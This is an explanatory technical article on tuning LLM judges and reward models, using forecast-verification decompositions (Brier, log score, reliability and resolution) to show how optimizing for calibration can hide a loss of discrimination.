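# Optimizing LLM judges and reward models: when calibration improves and discrimination is lost

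## What do LLM judges and reward models produce, and how are they optimized?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers written by AI systems. Developers tune judges so that their scores agree more closely with human ratings. Tuning can lower a judge's measured error but make the judge worse at picking the better of two answers.

Reward models do much the same job as prompted judges. A prompted judge takes its criteria from written instructions, so a developer can adapt it to a new task by editing the text. A reward model is a language model trained to give an answer a single number, and its criteria come from the training data. It usually gives no explanation, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, while a prompted judge can write out its reasons. Developers rely on both for tasks such as judging short stories, where no program can check the answer the way a unit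 test checks code.

### Kinds of output

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is to boil it for ten minutes and then put it in cold water. Answer B is to boil it until it is done.

A pointwise judge rates one answer at a time. A typical instruction, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write its reasoning before the number. Answer A might get an 8 and answer B a 3. A pairwise judge reads both answers together and returns A, B or a tie; here it would return A. Some judges also rank longer lists of answers at once.

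Other judges return a probability, for example 0.75 that answer A meets the criterion "gives a usable time". One way to get this number is from the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.2, the judge's probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with written verdicts and with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The same 1.7-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 of 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with Yes/No probabilities and 0.835 with the probe. (Macro-F1 gives the Yes and No classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1.) The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labels. But even after the researchers fine-tuned the whole model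 on labelled verdicts, its written verdicts reached only 0.708. A model's activations can evidently contain information about quality that is missing from its written verdicts.

A reward model outputs a scalar reward, a number with no fixed scale. If answer A gets 2.1 and answer B gets 0.7, the usual conversion applies a logistic function to the difference, 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), which gives about a 0.80 chance that a person would prefer A. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change that probability. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the difference matters, so a reward of 2.1 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

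The format also limits how many differences a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored the same 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and most of their scores were multiples of five. After adjusting for how unevenly the judges used those values, the researchers estimated that the scale had roughly 7 to 12 effective levels. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, and the final pick among them was random.

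Pointwise ratings have two other weaknesses, which *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) documents for 12 judge models. The models' ratings of the same answer varied from run to run, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good when judged alone.

### Reference labels and their noise

Developers tune a judge towards reference labels, which are ratings or verified outcomes treated as the right verdicts on answers. For a maths problem, the label can be based on a known solution. For most other tasks, it comes from people or from a stronger model used in their place.

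A single preference label can require several processing steps, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. Three to five annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the item if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, partly because of this filtering. The published data include the pairs that people found closest, those that averaged out to zero, but the researchers left them out when they trained reward models.

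Without such filtering, disagreement is easy to find. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a code change. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it captured the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same rating on 8.5% of messages for the first criterion and 21% for the second. On nearly half of the messages, the ratings spanned two points or more. Studies of judges commonly collapse ratings like these into a median or mean and treat the result as the truth. But a mean of 3 can come from three people who all chose 3 or from three who chose 1, 4 and 4.

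Preference labels are noisy partly because annotators make mistakes and partly because people want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design among the factors that affect human preferences, and adds that some questions have no single correct preference. For example, one reader may want detail that another finds tiresome. The amount of noise also varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with trained annotators, and 47.77% in SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. These are only estimates because nobody has a clean set of labels to count the errors against.

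Labels from a stronger model are cheaper, but they reflect that model's tendencies. Xie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label their data, then had people check 600 of its decisions. Weighted agreement was 90.9%, and most disagreements were on soft criteria such as completeness and clarity.

### Optimizing the prompt

Prompt optimization changes the judge's prompt but not the model itself. The developer runs the judge on a set of labelled items and computes a score for how well its outputs match the labels. An optimizer then proposes a new prompt and runs the judge with it on labelled items. If the score improves, the optimizer keeps the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Much of this work uses DSPy, an open-source toolkit. A DSPy optimizer takes a program to improve (here, the judge), a metric that scores the program's output, and some training inputs, sometimes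 only five or ten.

*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a Dropbox judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search query on a scale from 1 to 5. Dropbox wanted to move the judge from OpenAI's o3 to a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, but the old prompt worked badly on the new model. Dropbox measured error as the average squared difference between the judge's ratings and human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and counted unreadable output as completely wrong. Optimizing the prompt cut this error from 8.83 to 4.86. The ratings moved closer to the human ones, but squared error alone doesn't show whether the new prompt puts two documents in the right order more often.

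The optimizers differ mainly in how they come up with the next prompt:

- GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gives a language model the current prompt, a record of what happened on a few items and written feedback on the errors, and asks for a revision. It keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some item, but at the end it returns the one with the highest average score.
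- MIPRO, introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), drafts many instructions and sets of worked examples in advance. A statistical model then estimates which combinations are worth trying.
- SIMBA, which DSPy also supplies, looks for items on which repeated runs get very different scores. It then adds either a rule that the model writes for itself or a successful run as an example.
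- Rubric rewriting changes only the scoring criteria. In the version by Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions, and the best scorer among those twelve and the old one wins.
- Example selection leaves the instructions as they are and searches for a good set of labelled examples to put in the prompt, for instance by adding, removing or swapping one at a time.

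These runs can use very few labelled examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding examples drawn from 20 labelled items raised a judge's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86. The test set had ten items, so a few changed scores could account for the gain. MLflow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, can align a judge with a single command, which runs SIMBA by default and accepts as few as ten labelled records.

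Every method uses the metric to choose which prompt to keep. Unless a developer adds constraints, the program can generate a prompt that drops the rubric or alters the task. At Dropbox, some generated prompts shrank the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4 and others copied phrases from the training documents, so the engineers had to forbid both.

### Optimizing the weights

Developers who can train the model itself can also use supervised fine-tuning. They show it answers paired with correct verdicts and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it produces similar verdicts. Xie and colleagues did this with training examples that each contained a question, an answer, a full rubric and GPT-4o's list of Yes/No verdicts. Their probe is a lighter variant that trains only the small classifier on top of the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Labelling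 500 answers for the probe they later used in training cost about $2.43.

In reinforcement learning, the judge produces its own verdict, often after some written reasoning, instead of learning to copy an example verdict. Training then makes responses whose verdicts match the label more likely. *Omni-Reward* (2025) trained a pairwise judge this way on 10,000 samples, with a reward based on comparing the predicted preference with the true one.

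The standard way to build a scalar reward model is to train it on preference pairs, in which people chose one answer and rejected the other. Developers start with a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number instead of the next word. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, pushes the chosen answer's number above the rejected one's and depends only on the difference between the two, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Unlike the error metrics at Dropbox and in *PromptOps*, this objective directly rewards putting the two answers in the right order.

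### What the judges are for

In best-of-n selection, a system samples n candidate answers to the same prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, stresses that best-of-n selection requires only the relative order of the candidates for each prompt. A judge whose scores are all two points too high will choose as well as one whose scores are exact.

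Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as the reward for training another model. Xie and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. With the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as judge, the trained model's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. The 8-billion-parameter probe matched the reference labels slightly better (0.864 against 0.835), yet the model trained on its scores reached only 0.506. The researchers suggest that the larger probes may have bunched their rewards at one end of the scale, leaving little difference between answers for GRPO to use. They tested only one training set-up and one family of models.

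A pass/fail gate compares each answer's score with a fixed threshold. Developers use gates to keep weak examples out of training data and to hold back answers that fall below a standard.

Developers also use judges to compare whole systems, by averaging scores over many prompts. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox tuned its judges to human labels, then used them to test new prompts for its chat agent against the prompt already in use. Averaging can partly cancel errors on single answers, provided the errors are not biased towards one system.

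### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if each score it gives matches the average outcome for the answers that received that score. Discrimination is how well its scores separate better answers from worse ones. Suppose people rated four answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge scores every answer 3 out of 5. The judge is calibrated on these answers because their average human rating is also 3. But it has no discrimination, so if asked to choose the best of the four, it could only pick at random.

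A harsh judge might score the same answers 1, 2, 2 and 3. Every score is one point too low, so the judge is poorly calibrated, but it ranks the answers in the same order as people did. Its mean squared error is 1.0, against 0.5 for the judge that always gives a 3. A developer who replaced the harsh judge with the constant one would halve the error but lose all ability to choose between answers. The harsh judge is also easier to correct, because adding one point to each score removes its error, whereas no adjustment to the constant judge's scores can recover which answer was best. Weather forecasters met the same problem long ago and have a formula that measures calibration and discrimination separately.

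## How does forecast verification separate reliability from resolution?

Forecast verification means checking forecasts against what happened. A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and the day turns out wet or dry. Similarly, an LLM judge can give a 70% chance that an answer is good, and the reference label is "good" or "bad". The formulas that meteorologists developed to check rain forecasts therefore also work for judges that output probabilities.

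### Where the split comes from

By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One worry was that forecasters might state whatever earned the best grade instead of what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes this incentive. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes/no events counts only one of the two and runs from 0 to 1.

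Brier also reported on 85 real rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only 50% of the time when it was 80% or more. The high forecasts were much too high, but rain was still far more common after them than after low ones. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. He also warned that a close match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, since a forecaster can achieve it without ever giving a probability near 0 or 1.

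In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy turned this observation into a formula that splits the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), DeGroot and Fienberg used a related split into calibration and "refinement", and asked when one forecaster is better than another for every purpose. They pointed out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated "but clearly useless".

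*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) starts from a table that counts how often each forecast occurred with each outcome. An analyst can pick a forecast and look at the outcomes that followed it, which leads to reliability and resolution, or pick an outcome and look at the forecasts that came before it, which leads to measures such as AUC.

### Deriving the three terms

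Suppose a judge uses a limited number of score levels, as most judges do in practice. For each level k:

- pₖ is the probability that the judge gives at that level.
- fₖ is the share of answers at that level that are actually good.
- wₖ is the share of all answers that fall at that level.

The base rate, b, is the share of good answers in the whole set.

Start with the answers at a single level. A share fₖ of them are good, and each of these has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)². The others are bad, and each has a squared error of pₖ². The average error at this level is

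fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ²

which multiplies out to fₖ − 2fₖpₖ + pₖ². Adding and subtracting fₖ² turns this into

(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The term (pₖ − fₖ)² is the error from giving the wrong probability, and it is zero if the judge's probability matches the actual share of good answers at that level. The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the error that remains even if the probability is right, because the level contains both good and bad answers. It is zero only if the answers at that level are all good or all bad.

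The Brier score is the average over all levels, weighted by how many answers each level contains:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum with pₖ in it is the reliability term, REL. The other sum measures how mixed the levels are. If the judge put every answer at the same level, that sum would be b(1 − b), which is the uncertainty term, UNC. Sorting the answers into several levels makes it smaller. The average of fₖ is b, and the average of fₖ² is b² plus the variance of fₖ around b. So

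Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

The last sum is the resolution term, RES, and the full formula is

Brier = REL − RES + UNC

RES has a minus sign because separating good answers from bad ones lowers the error.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more practical meaning by comparing three sets of scores: the judge's own scores, recalibrated scores in which fₖ replaces pₖ at every level, and a constant score equal to the base rate. REL is the judge's Brier score minus the recalibrated one, which is the error a developer could remove by relabelling the scores. RES is the constant's Brier score minus the recalibrated one, which is the improvement over the base rate that the scores would offer after relabelling. UNC is the constant's Brier score.

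UNC depends on the test set, not on the judge. If 95% of the answers in a set are good, a judge can give every answer 0.95 and get a Brier score of 0.0475. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes similarly that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but has little value. So a Brier score of 0.05 may be excellent on one test set and worthless on another.

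RES also depends on the baseline. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983–2009, using an error score for temperatures in place of the Brier score. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin relative to the long-run average, but only 0.043 kelvin relative to a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature, because that prediction already captured part of the warming trend. When a judge must choose between answers to one prompt, the relevant baseline is the share of good answers to that prompt, not the share in the whole test set.

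Some judges output probabilities, such as 0.7312, that rarely repeat, so a developer has to group similar scores before calculating the terms. Siegert explains that the three terms may then not add up exactly to the Brier score, because the scores within a group differ slightly. With few answers per group, the calculation also makes the recalibrated judge look too good, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*.

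### Two judges compared

A hypothetical test set has 100 answers, half of them good. Judge A is the judge before optimization, and Judge B is the same judge after it.

Judge A gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 35 are good, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 15 are good. The actual shares of good answers are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, so both scores are off by 0.2:

- REL = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04
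- RES = 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04
- UNC = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Brier = 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25

Judge B gives 0.6 to 50 answers, of which 30 are good, and 0.4 to the other 50, of which 20 are good. Both scores match the actual shares, so REL is 0. But the shares are only 0.1 from the base rate of 0.5, so RES is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24.

Two other common measures show the same trade-off. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of good answers. It is 0.20 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. AUC is the chance that a random good answer gets a higher score than a random bad one, with ties counted as half. Judge A gives its high score to 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A good answer therefore outscores a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two tie with probability 0.7 × 0.3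 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The same calculation for Judge B gives an AUC of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

| | REL | RES | UNC | Brier | ECE | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Judge A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |

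A developer who looks only at the Brier score and ECE would choose Judge B. Optimization lowered REL by 0.04 and RES by 0.03, so the Brier score improved by 0.01. But given one good and one bad answer, with ties broken by a coin toss, Judge A would pick the good answer 70% of the time and Judge B only 60%.

The constant judge's scores contain no information about which answers are good, yet its Brier score is the same as Judge A's. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, note that the Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. A better Brier score alone therefore does not show whether calibration has improved or whether resolution has.

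Recalibrating Judge A would have been a better choice than switching to Judge B. Replacing Judge A's scores of 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 lowers its Brier score to 0.21 and leaves its AUC at 0.70. Recalibrating Judge B would not improve its Brier score, because its REL is already 0. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that, in general, recalibration can reduce the reliability term but cannot restore information that the scores have lost.

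They also show how to measure that lost information. In their example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of a good outcome and the other half have a 10% chance. A constant score of 0.5 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Scoring each case at its actual probability, 0.9 or 0.1, would give a Brier score of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 measures the available information that the constant score leaves out. The remaining 0.09 is noise that no judge could remove using the same information.

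A low RES may mean that the judge misses real differences between answers, or that the reference labels are too noisy for anyone to predict. RES alone does not show which. To tell, a developer needs an independent estimate of each answer's true chance of being good, for example from a much stronger model. The gap that Xie and colleagues found between their probe and the same model's written verdicts is a hint about which explanation applies.

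Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied Murphy's formula to language models in *Beyond Confidence*. They gave 12 models questions from 38 tasks and had them rate their own answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort the task took. They converted the ratings into probabilities, reported calibration error and resolution separately, and used AUC to measure how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones. On the easier tasks, the AUC of a model's best single rating exceeded that of its confidence rating by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open-source ones. The models rated their own answers rather than other models', but the results suggest that the question in a prompt can affect how well a model's ratings separate right from wrong.

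### Other scoring rules

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if stating the true probability gives a better expected result than stating any other number. The Brier score is strictly proper, by the derivation above. If an event has true probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p equals q.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes splits in the same way. The general version needs two quantities. The entropy is the expected loss that remains when a forecaster states the true probability. The divergence is the extra loss from stating p when the truth is q. For the Brier score, these are q(1 − q) and (p − q)². In general:

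- UNC is the entropy of the base rate.
- RES is the average divergence between the base rate and the actual frequencies fₖ.
- REL is the average divergence between the stated probabilities pₖ and the actual frequencies fₖ.

The other widely used rule is the log score, or log loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A judge that gives an answer a 0.5 probability of being good loses 1 bit whether the answer is good or bad. A judge that gives 0.9 loses 0.15 bits if the answer is good and 3.32 bits if it is bad.

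For the log score, the resolution term is the mutual information between the judge's score and the outcome, which is the average amount by which knowing the judge's score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is good. The reliability term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* develops this decomposition for weather forecasts.

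In the running example, UNC is 1 bit. Judge A has a resolution of 0.119 bits and a reliability term of 0.222 bits, for a total loss of 1.103 bits. Judge B has a resolution of 0.029 bits and a reliability term of 0, for a total loss of 0.971 bits. Judge A's resolution is still about four times Judge B's, as it was with the Brier score, but Judge A now scores worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 because the log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, such as the 15 bad answers to which Judge A gave 0.9. Switching from the Brier score to the log score would push a developer even more strongly towards Judge B. Recalibration again reverses the result by reducing Judge A's loss to 0.881 bits.

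### When one judge is a blurred version of another

Resolution is an average, so a higher value does not guarantee that a judge is better for every use. DeGroot and Fienberg describe a stronger relationship, called sufficiency, that does guarantee this. They adapted it from David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing experiments. One forecaster is sufficient for another if someone could imitate the second's forecasts by randomly altering the first's, without knowing the outcomes.

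Judge A is sufficient for Judge B because we can reproduce Judge B's results by randomly altering Judge A's scores. We switch each of Judge A's scores to the other level with probability 1/4, then replace every high score with 0.6 and every low one with 0.4. On average, the high group keeps 26.25 of its 35 good answers and gains 3.75 of the low group's 15. It ends up with 30 good answers and 20 bad ones, exactly as Judge B's high group does. Nobody could recover Judge A's scores from Judge B's in this way, because random switching only mixes the good and bad answers further.

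Anyone with Judge A's scores can therefore do at least as well as someone with Judge B's, because they could add the random switches themselves and then follow the same decision rule. Usually they can do better by leaving the switches out.

This holds only if they know what Judge A's scores really mean. Suppose a team publishes an answer only when it expects to gain points. A good answer earns 1 point, and a bad one loses 1, 2 or 4 points. The table shows the team's total for the 100 answers.

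| Cost of a bad answer | Judge A, taken at face value | Judge A, recalibrated | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 points | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 points | −25 | 0 | 0 |

When a bad answer loses 4 points, publishing an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being good is above 80%. A team that believes Judge A's 0.9 publishes 50 answers and loses 25 points, but it would publish none if it knew the true figure was 0.7. Judge A does at least as well as Judge B in every row only after recalibration.

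According to Bröcker, a forecaster that is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. The difference in resolution equals the average divergence between their recalibrated forecasts, which for Judges A and B is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Bröcker adds that the total score can still favour either forecaster if they are not calibrated. Poor reliability can outweigh better resolution, as it does for Judges A and B.

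For many pairs of judges, neither is sufficient for the other. For example, one calibrated judge might give 1.0 to 20 answers, all of them good, and 0.375 to the other 80, of which 30 are good. Another might give 0 to 20 answers, all of them bad, and 0.625 to the other 80, of which 50 are good. Both have a RES of 0.0625, but a team that needs a few answers it can fully trust should use the first judge, while a team that wants to throw out hopeless answers should use the second. Bröcker thinks it plausible that, in cases like these, the ranking of two forecasters depends on the scoring rule.

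### Discrimination, sharpness and other meanings of "reliability"

Meteorologists distinguish resolution from discrimination. To measure resolution, we group answers by score and find, for example, what share of the answers that got 0.9 were good. To measure discrimination, we group them by outcome and find what share of the good answers got 0.9. Both figures are 70% for Judge A, but only because half of the answers are good.

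Suppose Judge A now scores 1,000 answers, of which only 100 are good. It still gives 0.9 to 70% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, or 70 good and 270 bad, so only about 21% of the answers scored 0.9 are good. The AUC is still 0.70, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of good answers. But RES falls from 0.04 to about 0.006, and REL rises from 0.04 to about 0.166. Both changes come entirely from the test set, since the judge scores good and bad answers as before. Developers should therefore compare RES only between judges that scored the same answers, or at least answer sets with the same base rate.

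Sharpness is the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1. It depends only on the scores, not the outcomes. A judge that gave 0.9 or 0.1 according to a coin toss would be as sharp as Judge A, but its RES would be 0 and its Brier score 0.41. Sharpness is informative only if the judge is calibrated. In that case pₖ equals fₖ, so the variance of the scores equals RES. Bröcker notes that some writers use "sharpness" as another name for the resolution term.

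"Reliability" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. In forecast verification it means calibration, and REL measures miscalibration, so a lower REL is better. In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, it means consistency, such as similar results when a test is repeated or agreement between raters. A judge that gives every answer 0.9 is perfectly consistent, yet its REL is 0.16 on a set where half of the answers are good. Conversely, randomly switching Judge A's scores to imitate Judge B would give the same answer different scores on different runs, but those scores would be calibrated. When a paper describes an LLM judge as "highly reliable", readers should check whether that means calibrated or consistent.

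### Resolution does not depend on direction

The formula for RES contains the actual frequencies fₖ but not the judge's scores pₖ, which are used only to sort the answers into groups. RES is therefore the same whether the group with the most good answers has the highest score or the lowest.

If half of the answers are good, a judge that gives 0 to every good answer and 1 to every bad one has a RES of 0.25, the highest possible value, because its scores separate the two groups perfectly. But its REL and Brier score are both 1, and its AUC is 0. Swapping Judge A's two scores has a similar but milder effect. RES stays at 0.04, but REL rises to 0.36 and the Brier score to 0.57, while the AUC drops to 0.30.

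This makes sense for weather forecasts, because anyone who notices that it always rains when a forecaster predicts sun can use the forecasts by reversing them. But a best-of-n system keeps the answer with the highest score, so with the reversed judge it would keep a bad answer whenever one was available.

A partial reversal is harder to notice. Suppose a judge sorts answers into three equal groups with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the shares of good answers are 20%, 80% and 50%, respectively. RES is 0.06, which is higher than Judge A's. But half of the answers with the top score are good, the same share as in the whole set, so choosing from that group is no better than choosing at random.

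DeGroot and Fienberg discuss a condition that rules this out. A forecaster is "semi-calibrated" if the actual frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The probabilities can be wrong as long as the order is right. Judge A meets this condition, but the three-level judge does not. The usual recalibration methods would not put the three groups in the right order, because they never let the recalibrated score fall as the original score rises. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend this restriction because it preserves the judge's ranking, apart from possible new ties. To correct the order, a developer would have to replace each score with the actual frequency for its group, so that 0.9 became 0.5 and 0.6 became 0.8.

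## Why does an optimizer accept a loss of discrimination?

An optimizer keeps a new version of a judge if it does better on the metric than the old one. When the metric is the Brier score, both versions score the same labelled answers, so UNC is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

Brier(new) − Brier(old) = [REL(new) − REL(old)] − [RES(new) − RES(old)]

The new judge has the lower Brier score whenever REL falls by more than RES does. From Judge A to Judge B, REL fell by 0.04 and RES by 0.03, so the optimizer would keep Judge B. The same condition holds for the log score and every other strictly proper score, with REL and RES measured in that score's units.

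REL cannot fall below zero, so the old judge's REL limits how much resolution the optimizer can give up. If the old judge is perfectly calibrated, any loss of resolution raises the Brier score and the optimizer rejects the change. Judge A's REL and RES are both 0.04, so a well-calibrated new judge could get a lower Brier score with almost no resolution. Suppose a new judge gives 0.51 to half of the answers and 0.49 to the other half, and these scores match the share of good answers in each half. Its Brier score is 0.2499, just below Judge A's 0.25, so the optimizer would keep it. But given one good and one bad answer, it would pick the good one only 51% of the time, against 70% for Judge A.

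Gains in calibration are probably also easier to find than gains in discrimination. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "avoid extreme scores unless you are certain", can lower REL by shifting the scores of all answers. To raise RES, a new prompt has to make the judge detect something about particular answers that it previously missed. An optimizer that tries a few dozen prompts may well find a general instruction to be cautious before a better criterion.

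### Why the trade is unnecessary

Developers can get the gain in calibration without changing the judge. For example, recalibrating Judge A's scores to 0.7 and 0.3 gave a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for Judge B.

This works for any pair of judges. Recalibrating the old judge removes its REL and leaves a Brier score of UNC − RES(old). The new judge's Brier score is UNC − RES(new) + REL(new), where REL(new) is at least zero. So if the new judge has less resolution, the recalibrated old judge has a better Brier score, however well calibrated the new one is. Bröcker also proves that no other mapping of a judge's scores has a better expected score than recalibration.

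Recalibration needs labels, however, and the share of good answers in a labelled sample differs somewhat from the true share, f. With n labelled answers at a score level, this sampling error adds f(1 − f)/n, on average, to the squared error on new answers. Judge A has 50 labelled answers at each level, so the extra error is 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.0042, and its recalibrated Brier score on new answers would be about 0.214. With only five per level, the extra error would be 0.042 and the score about 0.252, worse than Judge B's. Recalibrated Judge A would score better than Judge B only with more than seven labels per level, so MLflow's minimum of ten records would be too few here. Ten labels would also be too few for an optimizer to be confident that Judge B was an improvement. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn against recalibrating a classifier on the data used to train it, because its calibration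 can then look better than it is.

### What recalibration cannot restore

Recalibration cannot turn Judge B's scores back into Judge A's, because it must give the same new score to any two answers that had the same old score. It can merge score levels but cannot split them, so the new scores cannot have more resolution than the old ones.

Merging levels can lower resolution without any sign of trouble in the calibration. Suppose a third of all answers are at a level where 60% are good, another third are at a level where 80% are good, and a developer maps both levels to 0.7. The new score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the merged group is good. But RES falls by

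w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × (f₁ − f₂)²

which is 1/6 × 0.2², or about 0.007. An answer from the better group now looks exactly like one from the worse group.

A new prompt can avoid this limit because the judge rereads the answers. In the egg example, telling the judge to check for a usable cooking time might help it separate "ten minutes" from "until it is done". Telling it to give a middling score when in doubt might make the two harder to separate. The Brier score could fall in either case.

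Developers can protect against a loss of discrimination by keeping the old judge's scores alongside the new ones. Anyone with both sets can ignore either one, so together they have at least as much resolution as the better judge's scores alone.

### The same trade with numerical ratings

Many judges give ratings instead of probabilities, and developers measure how far these are from human ratings. Dropbox, for example, used the average squared difference. In 1988 Allan Murphy published a formula for numerical forecasts that does much the same job as his earlier split of the Brier score. It starts from a skill score, which compares the judge's mean squared error (MSE) with that of a constant rating equal to the human average:

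skill = 1 − MSE(judge) / MSE(constant)

A perfect judge has a skill of 1. A judge that does no better than the constant has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The formula, which Gómez, Barboza and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models*, apply to climate models, is

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (bias/s_o)²

For a judge, the symbols have these meanings:

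- r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings.
- s_f is the standard deviation of the judge's ratings (f stands for "forecast").
- s_o is the standard deviation of the human ratings (o stands for "observed").
- bias is the judge's average rating minus the average human rating.

The judge's mean squared error is bias² + s_f² + s_o² − 2r·s_f·s_o, and the constant's is s_o². Dividing the judge's error by the constant's and subtracting the result from 1 gives 2r(s_f/s_o) − (s_f/s_o)² − (bias/s_o)². The first two terms sum to r² − (r − s_f/s_o)².

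The r² term corresponds roughly to resolution, and the other two correspond to calibration error. The middle term penalizes ratings that are too spread out or too bunched together, and the last term penalizes ratings that are too harsh or too lenient overall. In *A Verification Framework for Interannual-to-Decadal Prediction Experiments*, Goddard, Gonzalez and colleagues describe correlation as a measure of "potential skill", because a forecast reaches the skill of r² only after its biases are corrected. Like RES, r² ignores direction. A judge with a correlation of −0.5 has the same r² as one with 0.5, but the middle term penalizes the reversal.

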